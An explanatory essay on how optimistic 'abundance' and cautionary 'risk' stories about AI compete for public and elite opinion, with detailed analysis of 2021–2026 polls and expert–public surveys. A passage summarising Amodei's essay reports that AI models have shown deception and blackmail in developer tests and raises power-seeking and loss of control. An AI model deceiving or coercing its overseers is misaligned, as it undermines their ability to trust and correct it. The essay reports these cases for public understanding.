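# How optimistic and cautionary stories about AI compete for elite and public opinion

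## What the two stories claim and whom they try to reach

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a matter of political dispute in the United States and, to varying degrees, in other countries. Much of the dispute is between two broad accounts of what the technology will do. The *abundance story* is that AI will bring large, widely useful gains (growth, cures, cheaper goods, national strength), so delay is harmful. The *risk story* is that AI threatens serious harm, from job loss and misuse to loss of human control, so restraint is warranted. Calling them stories does not imply that they are true or false. Each combines a forecast with advice, and many people accept one of the forecasts without accepting the advice that goes with it.

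### The abundance story

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) gave this story its least compromising form in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argues that economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he says, so only technology can drive growth indefinitely. New technology lets each worker produce more, which lowers prices and so works like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product. He says wages rise too, because markets pay workers according to what they produce. He answers the worry that a few companies will keep the proceeds by citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that will speed all of this up and find new cures. He also holds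 that democracies which fall behind in technology lose to autocratic rivals.

If Andreessen is right, the main danger is delay. Suppose a rule slows research, and a cure that could have arrived in 2030 arrives in 2032. On this view, the rule caused every death from the disease in between, though nobody can name the people it killed. Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder". He therefore wants policymakers to leave developers and markets alone and, above all, to abandon the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a serious possible harm justifies holding a technology back before anyone has proved the harm. His investment firm, a16z, still promotes the essay. In January 2026 it re-posted a conversation about it between the firm's founders, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023).

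Andreessen's argument is weakest on jobs. He relies on comparative advantage, the idea that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying from others, because their own time is worth more elsewhere. This is a reason to expect that people will still have something to sell, but it does not determine what wage they would get once machines can do nearly all mental work. No machine could do that in the 300 years of history he cites.

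In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published a more careful version, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks what extra intelligence can speed up and what would hold it back. Experiments on living cells take time, data are often scarce, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and clinical trials need permission. Even so, he argues that biology owes perhaps half its progress to a tiny number of discoveries, about one a year, such as gene editing. More talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more, and he pictures AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments as well as analysing the results. He calls this guesswork, but a sceptic can at least test his argument one bottleneck at a time.

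### The risk story

The risk story covers two sets of worries. *Near-term harms*, such as job loss, fraud, bias and damage to children, are already occurring or expected soon. *Existential risk* is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Someone can take either set seriously and dismiss the other.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) is one of the fullest statements of the cautionary story. Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears around 2027 and works ten times as fast as everyone else. In this scenario, a national security adviser would have five worries. The newcomers might have hostile aims of their own. They might follow orders, and so give terrorists the means of mass destruction. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.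 They might trade peacefully and still put much of the world out of work. The speed of change might also destabilise societies in unforeseen ways.

The oldest argument that AI will develop hostile aims is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so a capable AI system will learn to seek power. Amodei thinks this mistakes a neat theory for proof, and his own argument relies on fewer assumptions. Developers already see AI models behave in ways they did not intend, including deception and blackmail in tests. He argues that some such behaviours will be persistent and some will be destructive, and that more capable models could do more damage. His argument makes catastrophe a real possibility, but not inevitable or even probable.

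In the cautionary story, the main danger is haste. Its supporters argue that haste is a worse mistake than delay because a loss of control over AI could be permanent, while a delay would end and the cures would still arrive, though late. Supporters of the abundance story reply that the harm from delay is certain while the catastrophe is speculative, and that rival countries will not wait.

Cautionary writers propose policies that range from mild to drastic. In January 2026 Amodei wanted limited rules while evidence accumulated. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers, but he now thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation,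 goes further. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing AI vastly more capable than humans until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". That puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is the arrangement Andreessen most wants to abolish. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 makes an argument that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, which is that companies are racing to replace people in more and more roles and are concentrating power in unaccountable institutions.

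Most versions also include a call for government action before the harm is obvious. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives the reason that AI moves much faster than political institutions.

### Believing both

The two stories disagree about how fast AI development should go and who has to prove what before a company may proceed. Their forecasts are compatible, since AI could both cure cancers and put accountants out of work.

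Many people hold both views. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 50% called it good for them personally. Those shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% gave both answers, and the overlap could be far larger. In *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that Americans also expect AI to grow the economy but not employment. The mixture is not limited to the United States. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gault (2026) describes international Gallup data showing that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future.

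Company leaders often tell both stories together. Amodei opens his September essay with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He then warns of loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. His position is coherent because he sees the gains as the reason for getting through the dangers, and thinks less careful companies or authoritarian states would build the technology anyway if careful companies stayed out. In 2024 he said he talked more about risks than benefits because he thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits regardless, and because a company that dwells on the benefits sounds like a propagandist.

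Many listeners find the combination hard to believe. The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem*, a column from the Financial Times, argues that the mixed message has not helped the industry. Dossier's *The Midterms and AI's Credibility Problem*, by a commentator who favours AI, blames executives for frightening the public about a product they are racing to sell. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Thinks It Has a PR Problem* argues instead that people are angry about the future executives describe, however they word it, and that the industry has no good answer when asked why it keeps building. All three are opinion pieces, and although the poll figures quoted in Dossier show that Americans distrust companies that use AI, they don't show that the warnings caused the distrust.

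### The audiences

Both stories compete for the public and for several audiences that make up the *elite*, meaning people with unusual influence over AI or AI policy. An opinion's effect depends on who holds it. Members of the public can vote, buy or refuse a product, and turn up at a meeting to oppose a local data center.

Officials can write rules, block them or negotiate with other governments, so persuading even one may matter enormously. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when rival company heads backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, President Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins". Executives decide what to train and when to release it, and they can act without waiting for a law. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Experts have little money or authority,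 but officials and journalists rely on their estimates. Their views can also differ sharply from the public's. Researchers measure this with the *expert–public gap*, the percentage-point difference between the shares of experts and of the public who give the same answer to a question. According to figures from Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in the Irish Times column, 73% of experts and 23% of the US public expect AI to have a positive effect on people's jobs, a gap of 50 points.

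Investors choose which companies get the money to grow, and some can speak directly to people in government. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen, who was due to attend Schumer's forum on AI about a week after publishing the manifesto. Large donors pay for campaigns, research and advocacy, which lets them raise an issue that voters were not thinking about.

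### Measuring opinion

An attitude is what someone thinks about an issue, and *salience* is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. A voter may think AI is bad for the country but still choose a candidate because of rent. Surveys that rank worries measure salience better than ordinary polls do. In a Chapman University survey, covered in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), fear that AI will harm the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war. But people do not always vote on what frightens them. Dossier's commentator judged that AI was not the focal point of the November 2026 midterms.

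*Framing* means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out over others. Advertisers routinely use it to change what customers think about without changing the product. In Marketing Brew's *How do you advertise AI to an increasingly skeptical public?*, one strategist recommends talking about a tool that helps rescue stray dogs, and another advises leaving out the word "AI" altogether.

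The choice of answers can also shift a poll's results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that when the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, offered a middle answer, 37% took it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. In the ABC poll, where nearly everyone picked a side, 42% called AI good for society. The two questions also differ in wording, so the gap between 9% and 42% is not evidence that people changed their minds.

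A poll's results depend on who answers it. For a *probability sample*, pollsters draw people at random from the population, as Ipsos does when it recruits its KnowledgePanel from randomly chosen addresses. Anyone can join an *opt-in panel*. A website that pays visitors to fill in surveys will attract people who spend a lot of time online, and they may well use AI more than others do. Pollsters can adjust for age or education, but a bigger panel does not fix the problem, since it may only add more people of the same kind.

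In the Chapman survey, people who use AI a lot worry about it less, but this correlation doesn't show why. Marketplace's correspondent could not tell whether using AI makes people trust it or whether people who are optimistic about technology use AI more. Researchers can test for causes with a *survey experiment*, in which they randomly assign respondents different texts or questions. If half read about cures and half about layoffs, the groups start out alike on average, so the researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the text. They still learn only how people respond to a paragraph in a survey, not how they respond to a year of news.

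### How a popular view can lose

Low salience helps explain why policy may not follow the majority. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 60,000 favour a rule that AI companies oppose. If one in a hundred of those supporters would switch their vote over it, a legislator who blocks the rule loses 600 votes. The industry can more than make up that loss if its advertisements about crime or taxes win the legislator 1,000 votes. The rule may also be worth billions to the companies, which gives them good reason to hire lobbyists and follow each amendment, while most of the 60,000 will never learn how their representative voted. On this reasoning, low salience leaves the decision to whoever has organised, and elite beliefs then count for more than majority preferences.

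The argument has limits. Organised groups exist on both sides, and AI companies disagree among themselves. Officials may also heed public opinion on an issue voters currently care little about, because they fear that an accident or scandal will make voters care. Salience may also be higher in some places than others. The Irish Times column observes that economic upheavals tend to bring widespread gains but concentrate the harm locally, and people who are harmed locally have a strong reason to organise. They would probably resist a nearby data center more fiercely than a remote chance of extinction.

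Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were now driving many political decisions. A year earlier, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys and concluded that the US and UK publics may lean towards concern. This contrast fits the argument about salience, but it would also exist if officials had simply found the abundance story convincing.

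No single method can show who believes what, why, and with what effect. Polls estimate how many people hold a view at a given moment, though Dreksler and colleagues caution that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and that what people think, feel and do can differ. Surveys of experts, executives and officials allow a comparison with the public, and statistical predictors indicate which kinds of people are hopeful or worried. Theories of risk perception offer possible reasons for these views, and survey experiments can test whether a given text changes people's answers. Advocacy and political groups run *message tests*, which compare how audiences respond to competing messages and are worth reading with the sponsor in mind. Company filings record what firms tell investors under a legal duty to disclose. The political record shows what elites did with their opinions, and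 election results and campaign spending can offer signs that opinion turned into votes and money. Earlier disputes, such as the one over nuclear power, suggest how long a split between experts and the public can last, though AI may not follow the precedent.

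## Polls of the public, 2021 to 2026

Americans have become more worried about AI since 2021, and nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and August 2023. The best evidence comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asks almost every year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, and 52% in the summer of 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021.

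In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that these learn to do human tasks such as recognising speech. From 2022 it dropped the explanation and asked simply about AI. The new wording probably had little effect on the trend, because concern differed by only one point between 2021 and 2022, and the 14-point jump came between two surveys with the same wording.

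OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, so the jump came during the months when many people first tried a chatbot. Prominent researchers and company heads were also warning publicly about AI then, so the trend line cannot separate the effect of the product from the effect of the warnings.

### Movement since 2023

Pew's overall figures have been flat since 2023, but opinion has shifted in some ways, including a steep rise in concern among adults under 30. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 (Bentley-Gallup, 2023) to 31% in 2025 (Gallup, 2025). Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose, and Americans seemed to be getting used to the technology. A year later the share was back at 39%, according to Gallup's *Americans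 Cool Toward AI* (2026).

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar turn. The share of respondents who said AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Another Quinnipiac release with the same title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports 53% in September.

Two pollsters who ask about harm found that Americans grew more pessimistic in the year to spring 2026, while the share Pew found to be more concerned than excited rose by only two points between the summers of 2025 and 2026. One possible reason is that Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was already more concerned than excited stays in the same category however worried they become.

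Expectations about jobs worsened in all three series. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's polls, which ask about the next ten years, the share rose from 73% to 79% in one year. In the Quinnipiac University polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

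Before ChatGPT, most people may have been hopeful about AI. Since 2020, Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, and the polling firm Zogby Analytics have asked people to choose between two statements: that AI has tremendous potential to improve life, or that it presents significant risks such as job loss, loss of privacy or data abuse. The share choosing the hopeful statement fell from about 52% in 2020 to about 43% in 2026, while the share choosing the statement about risks rose from about 33% to about 49%. The 2026 gap is much narrower than Pew's figures would suggest.

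Opinion on a local question can also change while the general view of AI stays about the same. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people twice, about four months apart, for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance, while opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%.

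### What a middle answer does to a poll

Probability samples from 2026 allow a comparison of five questions. Quinnipiac phones random numbers, and the other four pollsters use panels that they or their contractors recruited at random. The dates and sample for the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll come from Roser.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question | Positive | Negative | Middle answer | Gap (points) |
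|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28; 3,488 adults | Does more AI in daily life make you feel more excited or more concerned? | 9% | 52% | 37% | 43 |
| Gallup and Bentley | May 4–11; 3,270 adults | Does AI do more good or more harm? | 9% | 39% | 52% | 30 |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23; 1,397 adults | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 34% | 55% | None (11% gave no opinion) | 21 |
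| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19; 1,320 adults | Will AI's impact on the US over the next ten years be positive or negative? | 18% | 39% | 35% (another 8% unsure) | 21 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October 9–13; 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 42% | 57% | None | 15 |

The positive share is lowest in the three polls that offered a middle answer. Annenberg and Quinnipiac make the fairest comparison because both interviewed people in March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 17% of people in its spring survey expected a positive impact, 42% expected a negative one, 32% chose the middle answer and about 9% were unsure.

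Suppose Annenberg had not offered a middle answer. If 17 points of the 32% who chose it had moved to the positive side, 13 to the negative side and 2 to "unsure", the result would have been 34% positive, 55% negative and 11% unsure, which is exactly what Quinnipiac University found. A journalist could truthfully report that 17% of Americans were positive about AI, or that 34% were, but the gap between pessimists and optimists would only shrink from 25 points to 21. This split is only an illustration, because the real questions also differed in subject. One was about the country and the other about daily life.

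An NBC News poll published the same month is a better test because it asked the same registered voters two questions. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reports that 26% had positive feelings about AI, 46% had negative ones, and 28% gave neither answer. When asked to weigh risks against benefits, 34% thought the benefits were greater and 57% thought the risks were. The positive share was eight points higher on the second question, but the gap between negative and positive answers was only three points wider, at 23 points instead of 20.

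Pew's 43-point gap is much wider, and I suspect—

as many readers will—that the cause is the subject of the question: Pew asks about feelings. Quinnipiac University asked about excitement and concern separately and found 35% at least somewhat excited and 80% at least somewhat concerned, a gap of 45 points. In the same survey, only 55% expected more harm than good. At least a quarter of Americans were therefore concerned about AI without expecting it to do them more harm than good. People often worry about things they expect to be useful, as most parents of a teenage driver do. Pew's question is good for tracking change, but it is a poor guide to how many people think AI will turn out badly.

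*Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a contrary result from the polling firm HarrisX, which found 56% of registered voters favourable to AI and 36% unfavourable in July 2026. HarrisX offered no middle answer, but that can't explain the result, because Quinnipiac and Ipsos offered none either and still found more pessimists. Asking for a "favourable view", as pollsters do with politicians and brands, may lead people to think of the chatbot they use rather than AI's effect on society. The way pollsters recruit respondents can also affect results. Roser gives the extreme example of an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to its random panel and got 3%. Unless a probability sample repeats the HarrisX result, it is weak evidence against five polls that found the opposite.

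### Where Americans are hopeful

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas across its two surveys. Optimists outnumbered pessimists only on medical research, by 57% to 16%. Pessimists led by 58% to 12% on jobs and by 69% to 6% on privacy.

The enthusiasm for research doesn't fully extend to treatment. Quinnipiac University found Americans almost evenly split on health care, with 43% expecting AI to do more good than harm and 45% expecting more harm than good. Even if AI were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% said they would want both an AI tool and a human to read them, and 3% would want AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, interprets this as a lack of trust. It could equally be prudence, since a second reader may catch mistakes that a more accurate first reader misses.

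Cures are thus the most widely believed part of the abundance story. Belief in its other promises depends more on how the question is worded. Only 19% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to be good for "the economy", but in the online index that Berkowitz describes, people who expected faster economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 points. On job creation, pessimists outnumbered optimists by 30 points. People probably think of jobs and prices when asked about "the economy", but may not when asked about "growth".

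Public opinion on AI and national strength is even harder to measure. Only 5% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on "U.S. competition with China". Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey in September, reports that most Americans think the US must develop AI faster than China does. Annenberg's phrase is ambiguous, because a positive impact on competition might mean an American lead or a calmer rivalry. About 30% were unsure how to answer, more than in any of the other 12 areas.

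Americans are also less gloomy about AI's effects on their own lives than on the country, as the ABC poll in The Pulse of NH found. In an October 2025 survey by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, while 35% thought it that risky for the average American. The difference is largest for work. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 70% of respondents expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete.

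Both answers can be right. If AI eliminated one job in five, four workers in five would be right to feel safe even though there would be fewer jobs overall. But the personal optimism is weak. Only 3% of people in the ABC poll called AI extremely good for them, while 15% called it extremely bad. Worry about one's own job is also growing, up from 21% a year earlier in Quinnipiac's polling.

### Slowing AI or stopping it

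Most Americans want AI development to slow down. In an October poll by the news agency AP and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, partly because they hoped for medical breakthroughs and partly because of China.

Support for stopping depends heavily on what else people can choose. Quinnipiac University's September poll offered four options. In it, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. In a Politico poll that month, described in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured carrying on. That poll did not offer slowing down as an option, so many people who wanted it presumably chose the pause. A temporary halt is also easier to support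 than a permanent one, which few of CBS's respondents wanted.

These September polls came soon after Amodei's call for a slower pace, which may have raised the numbers. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. In that poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it bad. General attitudes had changed little, however, with 39% saying AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August.

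The wish to slow AI development is hard to reconcile with the wish to beat China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more and 23% said staying ahead did. The choice was a little loaded, since few people would favour irresponsible development. Quinnipiac University included a drawback in its question, and 86% still supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". Its pollsters did not ask whether people would accept waiting longer for medical cures or letting China lead, the drawbacks that supporters of the abundance story have in mind.

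Some people who accept the abundance story's forecast still want more regulation, contrary to much of its advice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 43% of people who expected AI's impact to be very positive said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### How many Americans fear extinction

The share of Americans who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously ranges from 17% to 73%, depending on the question. Quinnipiac University found the highest figure when it asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, 37% saw at least a significant one, and 17% thought it almost certain. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction. In *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026), 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, though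 very few ranked AI among their top issues.

These results are compatible because the questions require different degrees of belief. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could tell Quinnipiac's interviewer that she was very concerned. She might call the risk "moderate" or "significant" in the Politico poll but hesitate over "high" in the ABC one, and she would have to tell Jain's pollsters that extinction was unlikely. Across these polls, agreement falls roughly as the certainty required rises.

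The 73% figure therefore needs careful interpretation, because nearly half of those people were only "somewhat concerned" and the question contained both "could" and "potentially". Roser takes it to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is reasonable if very small risks count. The Common Dreams headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* likewise combines people who think extinction is almost certain with people who see a moderate risk.

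Some of this concern may depend on how the question is worded. When YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, 41% said they were. That is lower than Quinnipiac's figure, even though AI is a technology. YouGov's question didn't name AI, and it asked about something that *will* happen rather than something that could. If wording can change so many answers, people's views on extinction are probably not very firm.

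Americans also find other dangers more believable than extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs. Extinction ranked last of the five risks in The Pulse of NH's account. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. This is a problem for advocates who argue for restraint mainly because of loss of control, although 33% is a large minority for an idea that most people knew only from films a few years ago.

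### Other countries

Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, and concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) compares more than 30 countries on eight statements about AI, including whether it makes people excited or nervous. People in Indonesia and China were among the most optimistic, and Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement. Such differences can arise partly because people in some countries agree more readily with almost any survey statement, so a low score in Japan need not mean hostility to AI. Trust in AI at work was highest in India and Nigeria and comparatively low in Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

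Opinion also varies within Europe. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of people in the continental countries. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, 41% to 45% gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know.

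Dessewffy suggests that continental Europe has seen fewer of AI's downsides so far. It has had no wave of job losses attributed to AI and less conflict over data centers. 63% of Americans said a data center next door would be bad news, at least twice the share in the European countries. He also points out that weekly chatbot use was 65% in Spain, 47% in the United States and 37% in the United Kingdom, so greater exposure to chatbots alone is unlikely to explain Anglo-American hostility. His explanation is plausible, but a single survey isn't enough to test it. If he is right, continental opinion should turn more negative as layoffs and data centers arrive.

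## Surveys of experts, executives and officials set beside the public

AI experts in the United States are far more hopeful about AI than the public is, although the two groups share several worries. Most of the evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), which put many of the same questions to 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and to 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year.

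The public sample came from a panel that Pew recruits at random. Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so the researchers built one. They listed everyone who had written a paper for, or spoken at, any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. These included academic meetings on machine learning, conferences on ethics and fairness, and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. After removing people who lived abroad, the researchers had 8,377 names and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. The first 600 invitations brought very few replies, so the team waited for the autumn term, rewrote the invitation and, after a trial, offered a $25 gift card. Of the people on the list, 12% completed the survey.

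### Where experts and the public disagree

Except in the last row, the questions below asked about the next 20 years. "Positive" combines "very positive" and "somewhat positive".

| Answer | AI experts | US adults | Expert–public gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
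| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| Positive effect on school education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make humans more productive | 74% | 17% | 57 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | 25 (public higher) |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% | 52 |

The 73% of experts who were positive about jobs, a figure the Irish Times column also quoted, were answering a question about *how people do their jobs*, not how many jobs there would be. Only 19% of experts thought AI would lead to more jobs, while 39% expected fewer and a third expected little difference.

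The size of the gap also depends on which answer is compared. Experts were 39 points more likely than the public to expect a positive effect on the country, but only 20 points less likely to expect a negative one (15% against 35%). Another 33% of the public expected equal amounts of good and bad, and 16% were unsure. Much of the gap is therefore between experts who expect a positive effect and members of the public who expect a mixed one or don't know.

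However, the experts were as pessimistic as the public about the future of cashiers and journalists, and much more pessimistic about truck drivers. Pew Research Center found that 62% of experts expected fewer trucking jobs, compared with 33% of the public. This is probably because experts think more highly of the technology. Among them, 51% thought AI would already drive someone from one place to another better than a professional driver, while only 19% of the public did.

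35% of the public and 20% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years. The question did not mention extinction, and respondents could have had anything from car crashes to war in mind. Still, 20% is a large minority for the group that is supposed to be more optimistic.

### Where they agree

Few people in either group expected AI to improve politics or journalism. Only 11% of experts and 9% of the public thought it would be good for elections, while 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected it to harm them. The figures for news were similar. About two-thirds of each group were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each were highly concerned about biased decisions.

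The groups also gave nearly the same answers about regulation. Asked whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 56% of experts and 58% of the public chose "not far enough". This counts against the view that the public supports regulation out of ignorance. But the answers don't show what people want the government to do. A researcher who wants companies to test their hiring software for bias and a driver who wants a ban on driverless trucks would have chosen the same answer.

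Fifty-seven percent of experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Among the rest, most experts were comfortable with the control they had, while most members of the public weren't sure what they wanted.

Most experts and most of the public doubt the institutions that would have to manage AI. Among experts, 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, as did 62% of the public. For confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, the figures were 55% of experts and 59% of the public. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, Pew's Eileen Yam asked, "Who's supposed to do it then?" This distrust doesn't clearly favour either story about AI, because it can make someone want strict rules or doubt that any rules will work.

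### Who counted as an expert

Students made up 40% of the expert sample, so it was less senior than the word "expert" suggests. Of the whole sample, 66% worked at a college or university, 21% at a private company and only 2% in government. A conference list misses people who work on AI but neither publish nor give talks, including many engineers, and the people who replied may differ from the 88% who did not.

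Pollsters can weight a sample of the public to match the census. No such benchmark exists for AI experts, Pew's Giancarlo Pasquini told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, so the researchers left the experts' answers unweighted. In Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*, senior researcher Brian Kennedy answers "No" when asked whether the results represent all AI experts. The survey's margin of error, 3.1 points, covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for experts who were missing from the list or who ignored their invitations.

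The make-up of the expert sample matters because male and female experts disagree. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Men made up 74% of the sample and women 21%. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39.

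Ethnicity may matter as well. Half the experts were Asian, and 31% of Asian adults in the public sample expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 15% of White adults. If the public had the same ethnic mix as the experts, roughly 24% would have been positive instead of 17%. This estimate is rough, partly because Pew interviewed mostly English-speaking Asian adults, and one can't simply add it to the adjustment for sex. But neither adjustment comes close to removing the gap. Only 12% of women in general were positive, and female experts were three times as likely to be.

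Company experts were somewhat more hopeful than university experts (63% to 55%), but the sample included only about 210 company experts, so a difference of that size is close to what chance could produce. The two groups differed much more about the industry itself: 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts.

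### Whether newer evidence confirms the gap

When Pew did its fieldwork, only a third of US adults had ever used a chatbot. Its experts answered almost two years before Amodei and other company heads called for a slower pace, and before the layoffs and data-center disputes of 2026 became national news. The public has since become more pessimistic about jobs. Experts may have become more worried too, so the gap between the two groups could be the same or smaller today.

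Stanford's AI Index for 2026 shows a similar gap in nearly every area, but Rossi (2026) points out in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that the Index took its figures from Pew's 2024 surveys. The Index therefore neither updates the comparison nor adds independent evidence. Its use of these figures suggests that nobody had published a better pair of surveys by 2026, though it doesn't prove it.

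*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of experts alone. It covered more than 4,000 AI researchers, and the team believes it is the largest of its kind yet. They wanted to find out whether researchers share the opinions that dominate public debate, which they describe as the extreme promises and threats of a few powerful voices. The question matters because the experts whom officials and journalists hear most often are the heads of companies and a handful of famous scientists. The typical member of Pew's sample, by contrast, was a university researcher with less than ten years in the field.

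The gap is unlikely to be an accident of one survey, because other comparisons have found it too. A study of 71 AI scenarios, described in PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, found that experts saw lower personal risks and greater benefits than the public did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of US voters with AI experts. Both groups favoured regulation, but the voters thought large-scale risks to society were more likely and would do more damage.

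The *size* of the gap is much less certain, because it changes with the choice of experts. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* reports that 40% of experts expected AI to do more harm than good to criminal justice by 2040, while 25% expected the reverse. The same experts were strongly pessimistic about war, by 61% to 14%. Pew's experts were almost evenly split on criminal justice. The make-up of the samples may not be the only cause of this difference, because the two surveys also worded their questions differently.

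### Executives

Executives are much harder to compare with the public. Hatz and colleagues found that surveys of chief executives, managers, entrepreneurs and academics mostly ask about opportunities and risks for business or research. Respondents tend to be optimistic about health care, education, efficiency and profit. Their main worries are misinformation, inaccuracy and cybersecurity.

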